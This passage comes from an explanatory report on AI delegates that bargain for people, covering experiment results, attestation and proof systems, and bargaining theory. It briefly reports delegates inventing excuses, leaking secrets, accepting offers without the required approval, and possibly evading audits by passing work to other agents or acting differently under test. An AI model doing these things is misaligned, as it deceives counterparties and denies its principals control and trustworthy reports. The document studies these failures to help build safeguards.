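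A sample of 28 is too small to prove that people can't tell the difference. Even if 70% of people preferred Opus's results, a test of this size would fail to detect it about half the time. But these participants could compare several sets of results side by side, while a person in a real market sees only one and has even less chance of noticing that a better delegate would have got more.

A delegate can get a worse price and still represent the seller faithfully. One participant told Claude that the buyers would be coworkers and that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". For that person, a delegate that politely accepts two dollars less may be the more faithful one. The price gaps measure how good delegates are at getting money, but most sellers care about other things too.

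Picking the most capable model doesn't guarantee a larger share of the gains from trade. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Against the same seller, buyers using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 captured 37.9% of the gains, slightly more than the 35.2% captured by buyers using the weaker GPT-5-mini. Differences between companies were larger. When both sides used the same model, buyers captured an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models, so a seller who chose it for its general ability would have received an unusually small share.

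Better delegates can also benefit the people they deal with if the two sides have a lot to gain from trade. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each chip was worth a different amount to each player. Trades that people proposed by hand created an average joint gain of 3.11 in games where players could let an AI delegate move for them, compared with 2.68 in games where the same AI only gave advice. The researchers attribute the difference to the delegates' offers, which moved the group away from cautious one-for-one swaps.

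### How much the instructions matter

Some participants in Project Deal asked Claude to bargain in a friendly way, and others told it to negotiate hard and start with low offers. The aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold, what sellers received or what buyers paid. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that gap disappeared once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those sellers had named in their interviews. The delegates did follow their instructions. For example, one negotiated throughout as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, as its principal had requested.

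Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) held the model constant and varied the people who wrote its instructions. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, they found that the outcomes reproduced the differences between principals and even amplified them. Anthropic acknowledges that this is in some tension with its own finding. A delegate can follow its instructions faithfully and still fail its principal, because someone who is bad at bargaining may also be bad at telling a delegate how to bargain.

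In the supply-chain study, one instruction had a very large effect. It gave each delegate a number for how patient to be in negotiations where every round of delay reduced the deal's value for both sides. These numbers accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design could explain in how the two sides divided the gains. A firm's real cost of waiting is fixed, but the firm can give its delegate any number, so this is another case in which a principal may profit by telling a delegate something untrue. But both delegates knew both numbers, so the result depends on the other side believing the number it is told.

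The evidence may be mixed because numerical instructions affect outcomes more than instructions about tone. A delegate can use a patience setting or an asking price directly in its calculations, but if told to "negotiate hard", it has to decide what hard bargaining involves. Project Deal doesn't establish this, since people with more valuable belongings would ask for more anyway. In Project Swap, where Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected outcomes more than the instructions did.

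### Why a willing delegate can still get it wrong

A loyal, discreet and skilled delegate might still not know what to aim for, partly because people leave things out. One of Project Deal's delegates bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but nothing in a short interview had prompted him to list his possessions. People rarely mention what seems obvious to them, and they can't tell in advance which obvious facts the delegate will need.

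Delegates may also fill the gaps with made-up details. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its principal's dog, one of Project Deal's delegates explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a human online. This story was harmless, but an invented deadline or rival offer could commit the principal to a lie.

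A person's wishes can also change during the talks. The person's $100 limit for the disk space depends on another customer who would pay $100. If that customer drops out, the person would rather accept $70 than leave the space empty. If a new customer offers $130, $120 is too little. A delegate that holds to $100 in either case follows its instructions but doesn't serve the person. Updating the instructions helps only if the delegate acts on the update. In 30% of Liu's situations, the principal raised the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met only the old limit.

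People form some preferences only during the bargaining. Suppose the AI system offers to pay partly in kind, with $90 and a year of automatic backups. If the person has never thought about what backups are worth to them, the interview couldn't have uncovered an answer. Their answer may also depend on whether the delegate asks "Would you give up $10 for this?" or "Would you mind losing all your photos?" The delegate then helps form the preference it is supposed to represent, so comparing its choice with the person's stated preference would overstate its fidelity.

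Bargaining can also stir up feelings that a delegate doesn't share. A person who would have accepted $105 may refuse it from someone who opened with an insulting $40. A delegate that ignores the insult and takes the $105 goes against what the person wants at that moment. A week later, the person may be glad of the deal, or may still think the other side didn't deserve one. The delegate has to decide which of the person's wishes to follow, and its instructions seldom cover this.

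### Asking more questions

A longer interview is the simplest remedy. It takes place before the handover, so it doesn't make the delegate less binding, and Project Swap's results suggest that better information would help. But people delegate partly to save effort. In a chapter on AI agents in markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe users as trading decision quality against the effort they save.

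How much interviewing is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose a delegate chooses between two deals, one of which is worth $20 more to the person. If it picks the better one 61% of the time, as in Project Swap, perfect knowledge would add 0.39 × $20, or $7.80 on average. Few people would answer questions for another half hour to gain that. If the difference were $20,000, the same improvement would be worth $7,800.

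A longer interview also gives the delegate more to leak. The delegates in Liu's benchmark each had about five sensitive facts, and many delegates revealed some of theirs. If the delegate learns why the person needs money by Friday, it can plan around the deadline, but the counterparty may also coax the reason out of it.

An interview can't reveal wishes a person hasn't formed yet, so the delegate may need to ask again during the talks. In Liu's benchmark, asking uses one of the delegate's ten turns, and the simulated principal always answers clearly and at once. Even so, in 2% to 23% of episodes, the models accepted an offer or shared a document without asking for the approval they needed. Real principals would be slower to reply and might give vague answers.

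People generally want their delegates to check with them before acting. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of adults about 45 everyday and work tasks, found that people preferred to let AI do much of the work while a human keeps oversight, approval or the final decision. Zhu and colleagues found a similar preference in their chip-trading games. Each participant played once with an adviser that suggested moves, once with a coach that commented on the player's own plans, and once with a delegate whose moves the player could not veto. When asked which they would use again, 44% chose the adviser and 19% the delegate.

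Groups seemed to do best with the delegate, which few people wanted. Groups in an earlier experiment, who had no AI help, achieved 54% of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate was associated with 8 percentage points more, the coach with 3 and the adviser with less than 1. Zhu and colleagues argue that players with an adviser or coach weakened good proposals by changing or ignoring them. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because even the delegate's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for the three comparisons. Players also had 60 seconds per turn, and the AI used about 10 of them.

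The experiment provides little evidence about how faithfully delegates represent people's own wishes, because the researchers assigned the value of every chip. The delegate knew exactly what its principal was supposed to want, so a player who overruled it had no information to add. A real principal often knows something that the delegate doesn't. If the delegate had only the level of knowledge measured in Project Swap, many of the person's interventions would correct its mistakes.

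Whether asking the person a question weakens the handover to the delegate depends on when the delegate asks and what the answer can change. While the two sides are still discussing terms, a question only makes the AI system wait. Some questions remain harmless even after the AI system has committed itself. For example, if the AI system has no preference between getting the disk space in the morning or the evening, the delegate can let the person choose at any time.

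A question does harm when it lets the person reconsider the move. If the AI system has already cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the delegate then asks a selfish person whether to cooperate too, the person will choose to defect, and the result is the same as after a successful recall. As with recall, the AI system does better by cooperating only if this happens less than half the time.

The AI system can check what makes a readable delegate consult the person, so it doesn't have to rely on the person's promise to keep such questions rare. The trigger must be something the person can't bring about. For example, a delegate that consults the person whenever they send it a message gives them back the choice they were supposed to have handed over, while one that does so only when the AI system's disk fails a test leaves them little room to cheat.

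## Who can check each link between person and delegate

An AI system gains little from reading a delegate's code if the person then runs different code. When researchers suggested on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that advanced AIs could inspect copies of each other, a reader asked how an AI would know that its copy was accurate. The researchers replied that, to their knowledge, papers on open-source game theory, which studies programs that read each other, hardly address this. They thought advanced AIs might find a solution that nobody can foresee now, but might also find new ways to deceive each other.

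In Tennenholtz's program game, nobody has to check that a program is really the player's delegate, because the game runs exactly the text that each player submits. A real person who says "this is my delegate" is making five claims, which different parties have to check in different ways. Most of the checks use one of three tools. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular file. Attestation shows which program a machine has loaded. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a result follows from a particular computation, without revealing the computation's secret inputs.

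| Claim | Who can check it | Means | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| This code is what runs | The AI system, or anyone else who has the source code | Attestation, or a proof that a particular model produced the output | That the code does what its readers expect |
| The code controls the disk space | The AI system, with help from the storage company | A key that exists only inside the attested program | That the company will never restore the person's access |
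| This person authorized the delegate | The AI system, through an identity provider | A signed delegation credential | That the person understood the mandate and nobody stole their key |
| No second delegate or secret instruction exists | Nobody, in general | Hashes of the delegate's instructions and single-use mandates give partial evidence | That the person has no other way to undo the deal |
| The delegate represents the person's wishes | The person, perhaps with an auditor's help | Trial decisions and audits | How the delegate will act in cases nobody tried |

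### Matching the code to the machine

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's administrator can't read or change. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe how it works for AI agents. For the disk-space delegate, the steps would be:

1. The person publishes the delegate's source code. The AI system reads it, builds the program itself and computes the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
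2. The person loads the program into the protected environment, and the hardware computes the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The AI system sends a random number. The hardware signs a report that contains the program's hash, the random number and a hash of the delegate's input and output. The signing key traces back to the hardware's manufacturer or the cloud company.
4. The AI system checks the signature and compares the hash in the report with the one it computed.

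If the hashes match, the code the AI system read is the code on the machine. The random number stops the person from reusing an old report. The comparison works only if others can rebuild the program exactly from its source code, a condition that *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) also stresses.

Attestation is practical now. Jin and colleagues ran agents in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud, and the agents responded 25% to 38% more slowly than on an ordinary machine. Producing an attestation report took a tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. The machine cost 19 cents an hour. The checks caught every simulated attack, including a changed line of code and an altered reply. Protected environments now extend to the graphics processors that run large models. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), encrypting the traffic between the main processor and the graphics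 processor slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and a model with 70 billion hardly at all.

The person doesn't have to publish everything. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, a public program surrounds a private agent and controls what goes in and out. The hardware measures only the public part. A person could use the same design to keep their reservation value in a private model while the public program enforces the rule "open this disk only if the other side will open its own".

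This works only if the private part can't get around the public one, for example by running its own commands. The public part also has to enforce something it can judge reliably, and a rule about opening a disk is much easier to enforce than a ban on unsafe content. Jin and colleagues used the public part to run safety filters, one of which recognized only 54% of unsafe content, and they warn against presenting proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

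The larger weakness is physical access to the computer. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets through a device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that both require physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology of that name, treats physical attacks as out of scope. Cloud customers may accept this because their cloud company guards the building. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the person who supplies the delegate is the one likely to cheat. An AI system should therefore give little weight to a report from a computer in that person's home, and ask for one from a data centre that neither side controls.

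### Giving the program the only key

A genuine program may have no control over the disk. To gain it, the program can create a key pair inside the protected environment and put the public key in its signed report. The storage company then sets the disk to open only with the matching private key and confirms this to the AI system. The person never sees the private key, so they can't open or close the disk themselves.

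The AI system now depends on the storage company. Many companies restore access for customers who say they have lost a password, which would let the person recall the delegate. The company could promise to refuse such requests until the deal ends, but the AI system can't verify that promise by reading the delegate. With attestation, the AI system therefore has to judge whether the company will keep its word instead of whether the person will. This is usually easier, since the company has many customers and a reputation to lose.

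### Proving which model replied

If the delegate is a commercial model, it usually runs on its provider's computers, and neither the person nor the AI system can see which model replies. A provider might save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a statistical test that can often detect this when the provider substitutes 10% of replies. But an audit takes 200 requests, and partial substitution can't be detected from a single reply, which may be all that a one-shot negotiation depends on.

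A mediator could inspect the model privately and vouch for it. But Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that the mediator could safely take bribes to misreport what it saw, because no single agent could produce evidence of the cheating.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for a mediator:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This is a fingerprint that hides the weights but prevents the provider from switching to others later.
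2. The model replies to a prompt, and the provider's software records the arithmetic that led to the reply.
3. The software turns this record into a proof. It has to satisfy equations chosen at random, which a false record would almost certainly fail.
4. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The time needed to prove a model's computation has fallen very quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token (roughly a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles about 110 tokens per second on one processor for a model with 400 billion parameters (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, but producing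 one still takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally.

That overhead matters less for a negotiation than for a chatbot with millions of users. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model at 6.4 cents, which is trivial in a deal worth $120.

Anyone relying on a proof needs to know exactly what it covers. Solberg notes that FlashProve checks only one token by default, and that even when it checks a whole reply, a truncated reply passes as a complete shorter one. "I accept if you return the disk by Friday" could become "I accept". Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops. But they are not zero-knowledge and would gradually leak secret weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public. They also apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, whose preferred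 next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time, so the two sides would have to test that version and treat it, rather than the original, as the delegate.

Proving which weights were used is not enough if the instructions are secret, because the same model behaves differently when told to cooperate and when told to cheat. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes that the provider also commit to its hidden prompts. The AI system could then check that nobody had changed the instructions, but could not see them. To limit the work involved, Song's method checks random samples, and at its default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without failing the check. This is reasonable for catching a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model, but it does not protect a negotiation, where changing "reject" to "accept" may take one token. Lowering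 the limit to 10% of tokens raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and still allows a one-token change.

These proofs don't show that the model's reply has any effect, because someone still has to open the disk. An attested program could open it automatically when it receives a reply with a valid proof, which would combine the two methods.

### Showing who authorized the delegate

The AI system may also need to know whose delegate it is dealing with. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a system based on the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. It has four steps:

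1. The person logs in to an identity provider such as Google, which issues a signed token, a small file that identifies the person.
2. The person registers the delegate, which gets a token of its own. This contains an identifier and can also describe the delegate's abilities and limitations.
3. The person signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It sets out what the delegate may do and when its authority expires.
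4. The AI system checks the signatures, the limits and the expiry date before it deals with the delegate.

To create a digital signature, the signer's device combines a private key with the file's hash. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that someone with the private key signed exactly that file. A thief who copies the private key can produce equally valid signatures.

Versions of this idea are already in commercial use or development. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google payment protocol in which a user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a specific transaction, and a Visa protocol that identifies agents to merchants. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) works through an example in which a credential lets an agent trade up to $50,000 for its owner, Alice, between two set times.

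These systems mainly protect the person who delegates, so they tend to make authority easy to withdraw. South and colleagues suggest that a delegation token include an expiry time or an address where others can check whether the person has revoked it. If the person revoked the token after the AI system had cooperated, that would be a recall, so a credential for a binding delegate should allow revocation only before the AI system cooperates.

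A credential also doesn't show what the delegate will do, since a person can properly authorize a delegate that always defects. *VET Your Agent* (2025) distinguishes between authenticating who runs a program and authenticating what the program executed. The delegation token should therefore include the hash of the attested program, so that the AI system can check that the person authorized the same code it read.

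### A second delegate

A true copy may not be the only copy. The person might run one delegate that cooperates and another that uses an old password to get into the AI system's disk. Attestation covers one machine, and no test can rule out another delegate on a different machine, including one that is switched off until later. Asking for identification doesn't solve this, because software can operate under many false names at once, a problem that Sun and colleagues consider worse for software agents than for humans.

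Some forms of the problem have solutions. An attested hash can rule out secret instructions only if it covers the delegate's prompt and tools as well as its code. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes checks of this kind, which prevent an agent from running if its model, tools or system prompt differ from the approved versions. But it does not recheck agents that the request reaches later, so a delegate could escape the check by passing part of the job to another agent. *Provable Authority* addresses double promises, such as two delegates renting out the same disk. Its protocol sets aside part of the principal's limit before issuing a single-use authorization, so a second delegate can't use the same authority.

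The AI system only has to verify that no second delegate could change the outcome, not that none exists. If the attested program holds the only key to the disk, no other delegate the person runs can affect that disk. The problem remains for any powers the person did not hand over, and for secret side payments to a human who operates the delegate, which have the same effect as the secret contracts that economists studied.

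### What the AI system can ignore

The AI system doesn't need to check all five claims in every deal. If a program controls the disk, will open it for a cooperator and can't be overruled, the AI system gets 2 by cooperating, even if the person misunderstood the program or would have preferred a different deal.

This changes if the person has to do something later. Suppose the delegate promises that the person will spend a month writing software. If the delegate has badly misjudged what the person is willing to do, the work may be late, poor, or never delivered.

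The delegate's fidelity also matters to the AI system if the person could contest the mandate. Suppose a court might cancel the person's side of the deal after the AI system has opened its disk, leaving the AI system with 0. As with recall, the AI system should cooperate only if the chance of this is below one half. Suppose the chance is 5% when the delegate is faithful and 60% when it isn't, and the AI system assigns equal probability to the two kinds. If it always cooperates, it averages 1.35. If it can tell them apart, it can cooperate with the faithful kind for 1.9 and defect against the other for 1, averaging 1.45. Evidence of fidelity is therefore worth 0.1 to the AI system, but it would be worth nothing if nobody could contest the move.

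Existing law gives the AI system some protection. South and colleagues describe the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a principal can be responsible for whatever a reasonable outsider would think the agent was allowed to do. They also cite a case that Air Canada lost after arguing that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. But they are uncertain how courts will apply the older rules to AI agents that learn and act on their own.

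A signed mandate would settle many disputes, though not always in the AI system's favour. If the mandate ends the rental on Friday, an AI system that has read it can hardly claim that a month's rental seemed authorized. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, can also give relief to individuals who make a mistake while dealing with an electronic agent that offers no reasonable way to correct it. A deal is therefore more likely to last if the person can see and correct the terms before either side relies on them.

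### What the person cannot read

The person cares most about the delegate's fidelity to them, but is the party least able to judge it from the code. Their phone can check signatures and hashes automatically, but a matching hash shows only that this is the program they chose, and they may have chosen badly.

The AI system can read the program much better, but it's the wrong party to ask, because it may gain from the delegate's faults.

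A person can write instructions in plain language and have a model turn them into rules. South and colleagues recommend this, with the person reviewing the rules before they take effect, but warn that reviewers may miss subtle errors. For example, if the person says they need the disk "by Friday", the model might write a rule that ends the rental at midnight on Friday. The rule looks right at a glance, but the person needed the disk that morning. Reviewers will miss more of these errors when the rules are longer.

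Showing the person decisions instead of rules may work better. The delegate could present 30 typical offers and say which it would accept. If the person agrees with all 30 answers, they can be about 95% confident that they would disagree with fewer than one in ten typical decisions. Attestation is then useful to the person as well as the AI system, because it confirms that the version the person tried is the one that will negotiate. The person learns little about rare offers this way, and 30 questions may be more than most people will answer for a small deal.

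### An AI that audits the delegate

The person could instead hire a second AI to audit the delegate. The auditor could read the code, run thousands of practice negotiations and look for messages that trick the delegate into revealing secrets. If its report includes the delegate's hash, the person knows which version the auditor examined.

But the person can't read the auditor either. A third AI could examine it, and a fourth could examine the third, without the person ever reaching one they can judge for themselves. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) considers this objection for agents in general. Its main answer is that an auditor should publish a test that others can repeat, with the full results, instead of only a verdict. The auditor can also post a bond that it loses if a repeat of the test shows it exaggerated, and customers can use several auditors and stop trusting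 those that predict poorly.

The paper acknowledges that these remedies have limits. An auditor can profit from colluding with the delegate's supplier until customers notice, and can bias the results through its choice of tests. Learning from bad predictions takes many deals, so it is little help to someone who will send a delegate only once.

For some properties, the chain of auditors can end because nobody has to rely on the last auditor's honesty. If the claim is "this program never accepts less than $100", the auditor can supply a formal proof, and a small, well-tested program can check it. Someone still has to confirm that the proof is about the right statement and the right program. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's team, which wrote formal proofs for FlashProve, would not promise that its paper, its formal protocol and its running code all match, and that a human has to review the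 formal statements.

Nobody can prove that a delegate represents a person's wishes, because nobody can write those wishes down completely. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that when success is a matter of preference, a human typically has to specify the values and give feedback repeatedly. An auditor that works from the same short interview as the delegate will lack the same information. In Anthropic's trading experiment, such an auditor would have approved the purchase of a snowboard that duplicated one the buyer already owned.

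Auditors can also share faults with the delegate or with each other, especially if they run on the same model. Suppose the delegate has a serious fault 10% of the time and an auditor misses one fault in ten. The chance that a fault exists and goes unnoticed is then 1%. A second auditor that makes independent mistakes reduces this to 0.1%. But if every similar auditor would miss half of the faults that the first one misses, a second similar auditor reduces the chance only to about 0.53%, and adding more of them can't bring it below 0.5%.

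A person therefore gains more from adding a different kind of auditor than from adding more of the same kind. The new auditor might run on another company's model, conduct its own interview with the person, and take no money from the delegate's supplier or the AI system. Even this auditor could fail if the delegate recognizes that it is being tested, because attestation guarantees that the same program runs in the test and in the deal, but not that the program acts the same way in both.

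If the auditor can still stop the delegate after the AI system has relied on it, the person who hired the auditor has a new way to back out of the deal, so the AI system has reason to inspect the auditor too.

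## What the other side gains by reading the delegate

An AI system that inspects the code of a person's delegate can learn whether the delegate will keep its word, but it may also learn the person's reservation value (the worst deal they would accept) and how the delegate responds to pressure. The AI system can use either to get a better deal at the person's expense.

### The cost of an open limit

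Suppose the person is selling a disk drive and would accept as little as $60, while the AI system would pay up to $100. A sale creates $40 of gains. If both sides know both limits and neither has a bargaining advantage, an even split is a natural outcome. The price is then $80, and each side gains $20.

Suppose the AI system can read the delegate's code, which accepts any offer of at least $60, but the person can't read the AI system's code. The AI system offers $60 and keeps the whole $40. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), a study of when people reveal evidence about themselves, is motivated by the same problem, that someone who learns exactly what the other side will accept can set terms that leave that side barely willing to take part. This is also why a leaked limit cost principals so much in Liu's tests of AI negotiators.

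The person can respond by giving the delegate a false limit. If they think the AI system's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, the best limit to state is $80. The person then makes a sale one time in five and gains $20 from it, for an average gain of $4. An honest limit of $60 would earn them nothing, because the AI system would never offer more. But if the AI system would pay only $70, the false limit prevents a sale that could have helped both sides.

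### Why secret limits lose deals

Keeping both limits secret also prevents some worthwhile sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this is unavoidable under three conditions:

- Each side knows what the item is worth to itself, but sees the other's value as a random draw from a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
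- No outsider adds money.

No bargaining procedure can then guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless someone outside the deal subsidizes it. The simplest way to stop a buyer from understating their limit is to make the price independent of it, for example by charging the seller's limit, $60. Likewise, to stop the seller from overstating their limit, the procedure can pay them the buyer's limit, $100. Someone else would then have to supply the $40 difference. If both limits are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, the subsidy has to average at least $16.67 per negotiation.

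Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this case is for each side to name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, to trade halfway between the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of their limit plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus about $8.33. If the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $100, they name $65 and $75 and trade at $70. If the buyer's limit is instead $70, the buyer offers only $55 and there is no sale.

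Trade happens only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. About 44% of worthwhile deals therefore fail, but these are the deals with the smallest gains, so the two sides lose only 16% of the total possible gains.

An even simpler method is to fix a price in advance and let each side accept or refuse it, which requires almost no disclosure. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that this can preserve at least half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In the example, a fixed price of $50 preserves 75% of the gains on average. It would prevent this sale, though, because the person won't accept less than $60.

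The theorem can fail when only a few values are possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?* found that the impossibility fails surprisingly often for realistic sets of discrete values, but generally holds when the number of possible values is large. A used disk drive could be worth almost any amount to its owner, so the continuous case is probably the better guide here.

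### Disclosure with conditions

If each side could prove its limit to the other, the first condition of the theorem would no longer hold. But a side that proves its limit unconditionally can end up with none of the gains. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore studied programs that reveal private facts only to certain other programs.

In this model, each player has a type, meaning the facts that only that player knows, such as a reservation value. Each player submits a device that examines the other players' devices, chooses a move, and decides whether to reveal its player's type to each of the others. The device can withhold the type but can't report a false one.

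In the disk-drive sale, both sides could submit this rule: "If the other device is the same as this one, reveal my limit and trade halfway between the two limits, provided the buyer's is higher. Otherwise, reveal nothing and don't trade." Limits of $60 and $100 give a price of $80, and limits of $60 and $70 give $65. If the AI system changes its device to take advantage of the person's limit, the two devices no longer match, so the AI system never sees the limit and gets no deal.

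DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that devices like these can support any feasible outcome in which every player, knowing their own type, expects at least their threat point. This includes every efficient outcome. Earlier work on commitment devices without verified disclosure had to exclude outcomes that gave some player a reason to lie about their type. Verified disclosure removes that restriction because it makes lying impossible.

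The table compares the methods when the person's true limit is $60. The last column is an average over all possible pairs of limits between $0 and $100.

| Method | Price if the AI system would pay $100 | Price if it would pay $70 | Average share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system reads the person's true limit and names the price | $60 | $60 | 100% |
| AI system reads a limit that the person has overstated | $80 | No sale | 75% |
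| Both limits are secret, and each side names a price | $70 | No sale | 84% |
| Fixed price of $50 | No sale | No sale | 75% |
| Both sides reveal their true limits conditionally | $80 | $65 | 100% |

The conditions matter most when one disclosure reveals several facts. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, a country offers to divide a territory with a rival whose military strength it doesn't know. A strong rival could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also find a weak point that the first country could attack. The rival therefore keeps them out. If the first country thinks the rival is probably weak, it offers too little, and a strong rival goes to war. With conditional devices, the rival can admit inspectors on the condition that the first country's device rules out an attack on the weak point.

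The two devices don't have to be identical. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that simulate each other and check whether the other program discloses and cooperates. To stop the simulations from going on forever, the programs occasionally disclose and cooperate without checking, and a shared random signal makes them do so at the same time. A cheating program can gain a little from these skipped checks, at most about $2 if no player can get more than $100 and the programs skip the check 1% of the time.

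The result depends on the players starting with the same beliefs about how likely each type is, trusting the random signal and being able to read each other's commitments. They also have to settle on one of many possible outcomes, such as splitting the gains evenly.

The hardest requirement for a person to meet is that the disclosure be true. As with the false limit in the rental example, the AI system can't verify that the limit in the code is the person's real one. Choosing what to tell the delegate is part of the bargaining, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which covers every possible bargaining procedure, still applies. If both sides' true values remain private, even perfectly readable delegates can achieve at most 84% of the gains on average in the example.

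Conditional disclosure can do better when limits depend on facts that others can check, such as a signed offer from another buyer. An AI system's valuation might also be part of its code. If only the AI system's limit is verifiable, letting the person name the price would ensure that every worthwhile sale happens. But the person would then charge the full $100, so the AI system would have little reason to agree.

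### Releasing only the result

Conditional disclosure also has a practical problem, because the AI system has to read the delegate's code before it can decide whether to cooperate, and that code may contain the limit. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two solutions. One, much like Jin and colleagues' system, exposes only the module that contains the delegate's strategy. In the other, both sides put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the devices agree to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

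Another approach is to hide the price itself. If the AI system sees a posted price of $80 and knows how the person chose it, it can work out that the person's limit is $60. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how a seller can commit to a price without revealing it. The AI system states the most it would pay, and a zero-knowledge proof shows whether that is enough. If it states $70, it learns only that the price is higher. The calculations can run on a smartwatch.

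People have traditionally used a trusted mediator for this. Canetti and colleagues recount how the poet Goethe, who wanted to find out how much his publisher would pay for a poem, left a secret minimum price with his lawyer. The lawyer leaked it, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount. Cryptography removes the need for the lawyer, but it doesn't prevent lost deals, since an AI system that would pay only $70 still doesn't buy at a hidden price of $80. When a sale goes through, the price becomes visible, and the AI system can work out the limit before the next negotiation.

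The side that learns a limit may profit from proving that it will forget it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) gives an example credited to Wei Dai. A shop serves the same customer on two days. The customer's limit is the same on both days and is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. If the shop remembers the first day, the customer may decline to buy that day to avoid revealing a high limit, and the shop earns an average of $45 over the two days. If the shop provably forgets, it charges $50 each day and earns an average of $50 over the two days.

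Computers can make a promise to forget credible. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an inventor and an investor send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected hardware used for attestation. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention and the payment; otherwise, it deletes everything. Without this protection, the investor could take the idea without paying, so the inventor would reveal nothing.

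In the model, the inventor receives (1 + α)/2 of the invention's value, where α is the fraction of that value the inventor could obtain alone. If an invention is worth $100 with the investor's help and $60 without it, the price is $80. Stephenson and colleagues also allow for agents that make mistakes. In that case, a spending cap on the investor's agent and a right of refusal for the inventor's agent preserve most of the gains.

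The hardware protects a secret only if the companies that run it would expect to lose more than they gain by stealing the secret. Dividing the secret among several companies allows the hardware to protect more valuable secrets, because the companies would have to collude to steal them. An inventor whose secret is still too valuable to protect this way should reveal only part of it.

The agents also have to recognize when they are safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models answer a buyer's questions about an invention and scored how much they revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an unprotected environment and 0.45 when it described a protected one. A valid attestation raised the average only to 0.47, because three of the ten models became more guarded. A failed attestation lowered it to 0.09.

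None of the models was running in protected hardware, so the experiment measured only how they reacted to evidence. Their reactions suggest that a delegate's builders shouldn't leave this judgement to the model. Ordinary software could check the attestation and give the model the secret only if the check succeeds.

### A neutral mediator

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes a broader version of this arrangement. Each person's delegate asks what that person wants, then talks to a neutral AI mediator. The mediator receives private information from both sides without passing it on, looks for deals that both would like, and proposes them to the delegates. A trusted third party could run the mediator. When more is at stake, cryptography could secure it and its code could be public.

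Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes use doesn't exist yet, and that nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably serve a person's deeper interests. Confidential negotiation can also help people make harmful deals, such as agreements to fix prices.

Even a perfectly secure mediator can't tell whether the person's true limit is $60 or $80. Forethought concedes that impossibility theorems like Myerson and Satterthwaite's mean people will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. It hopes to make such cases rare, unprofitable or hard to recognize.

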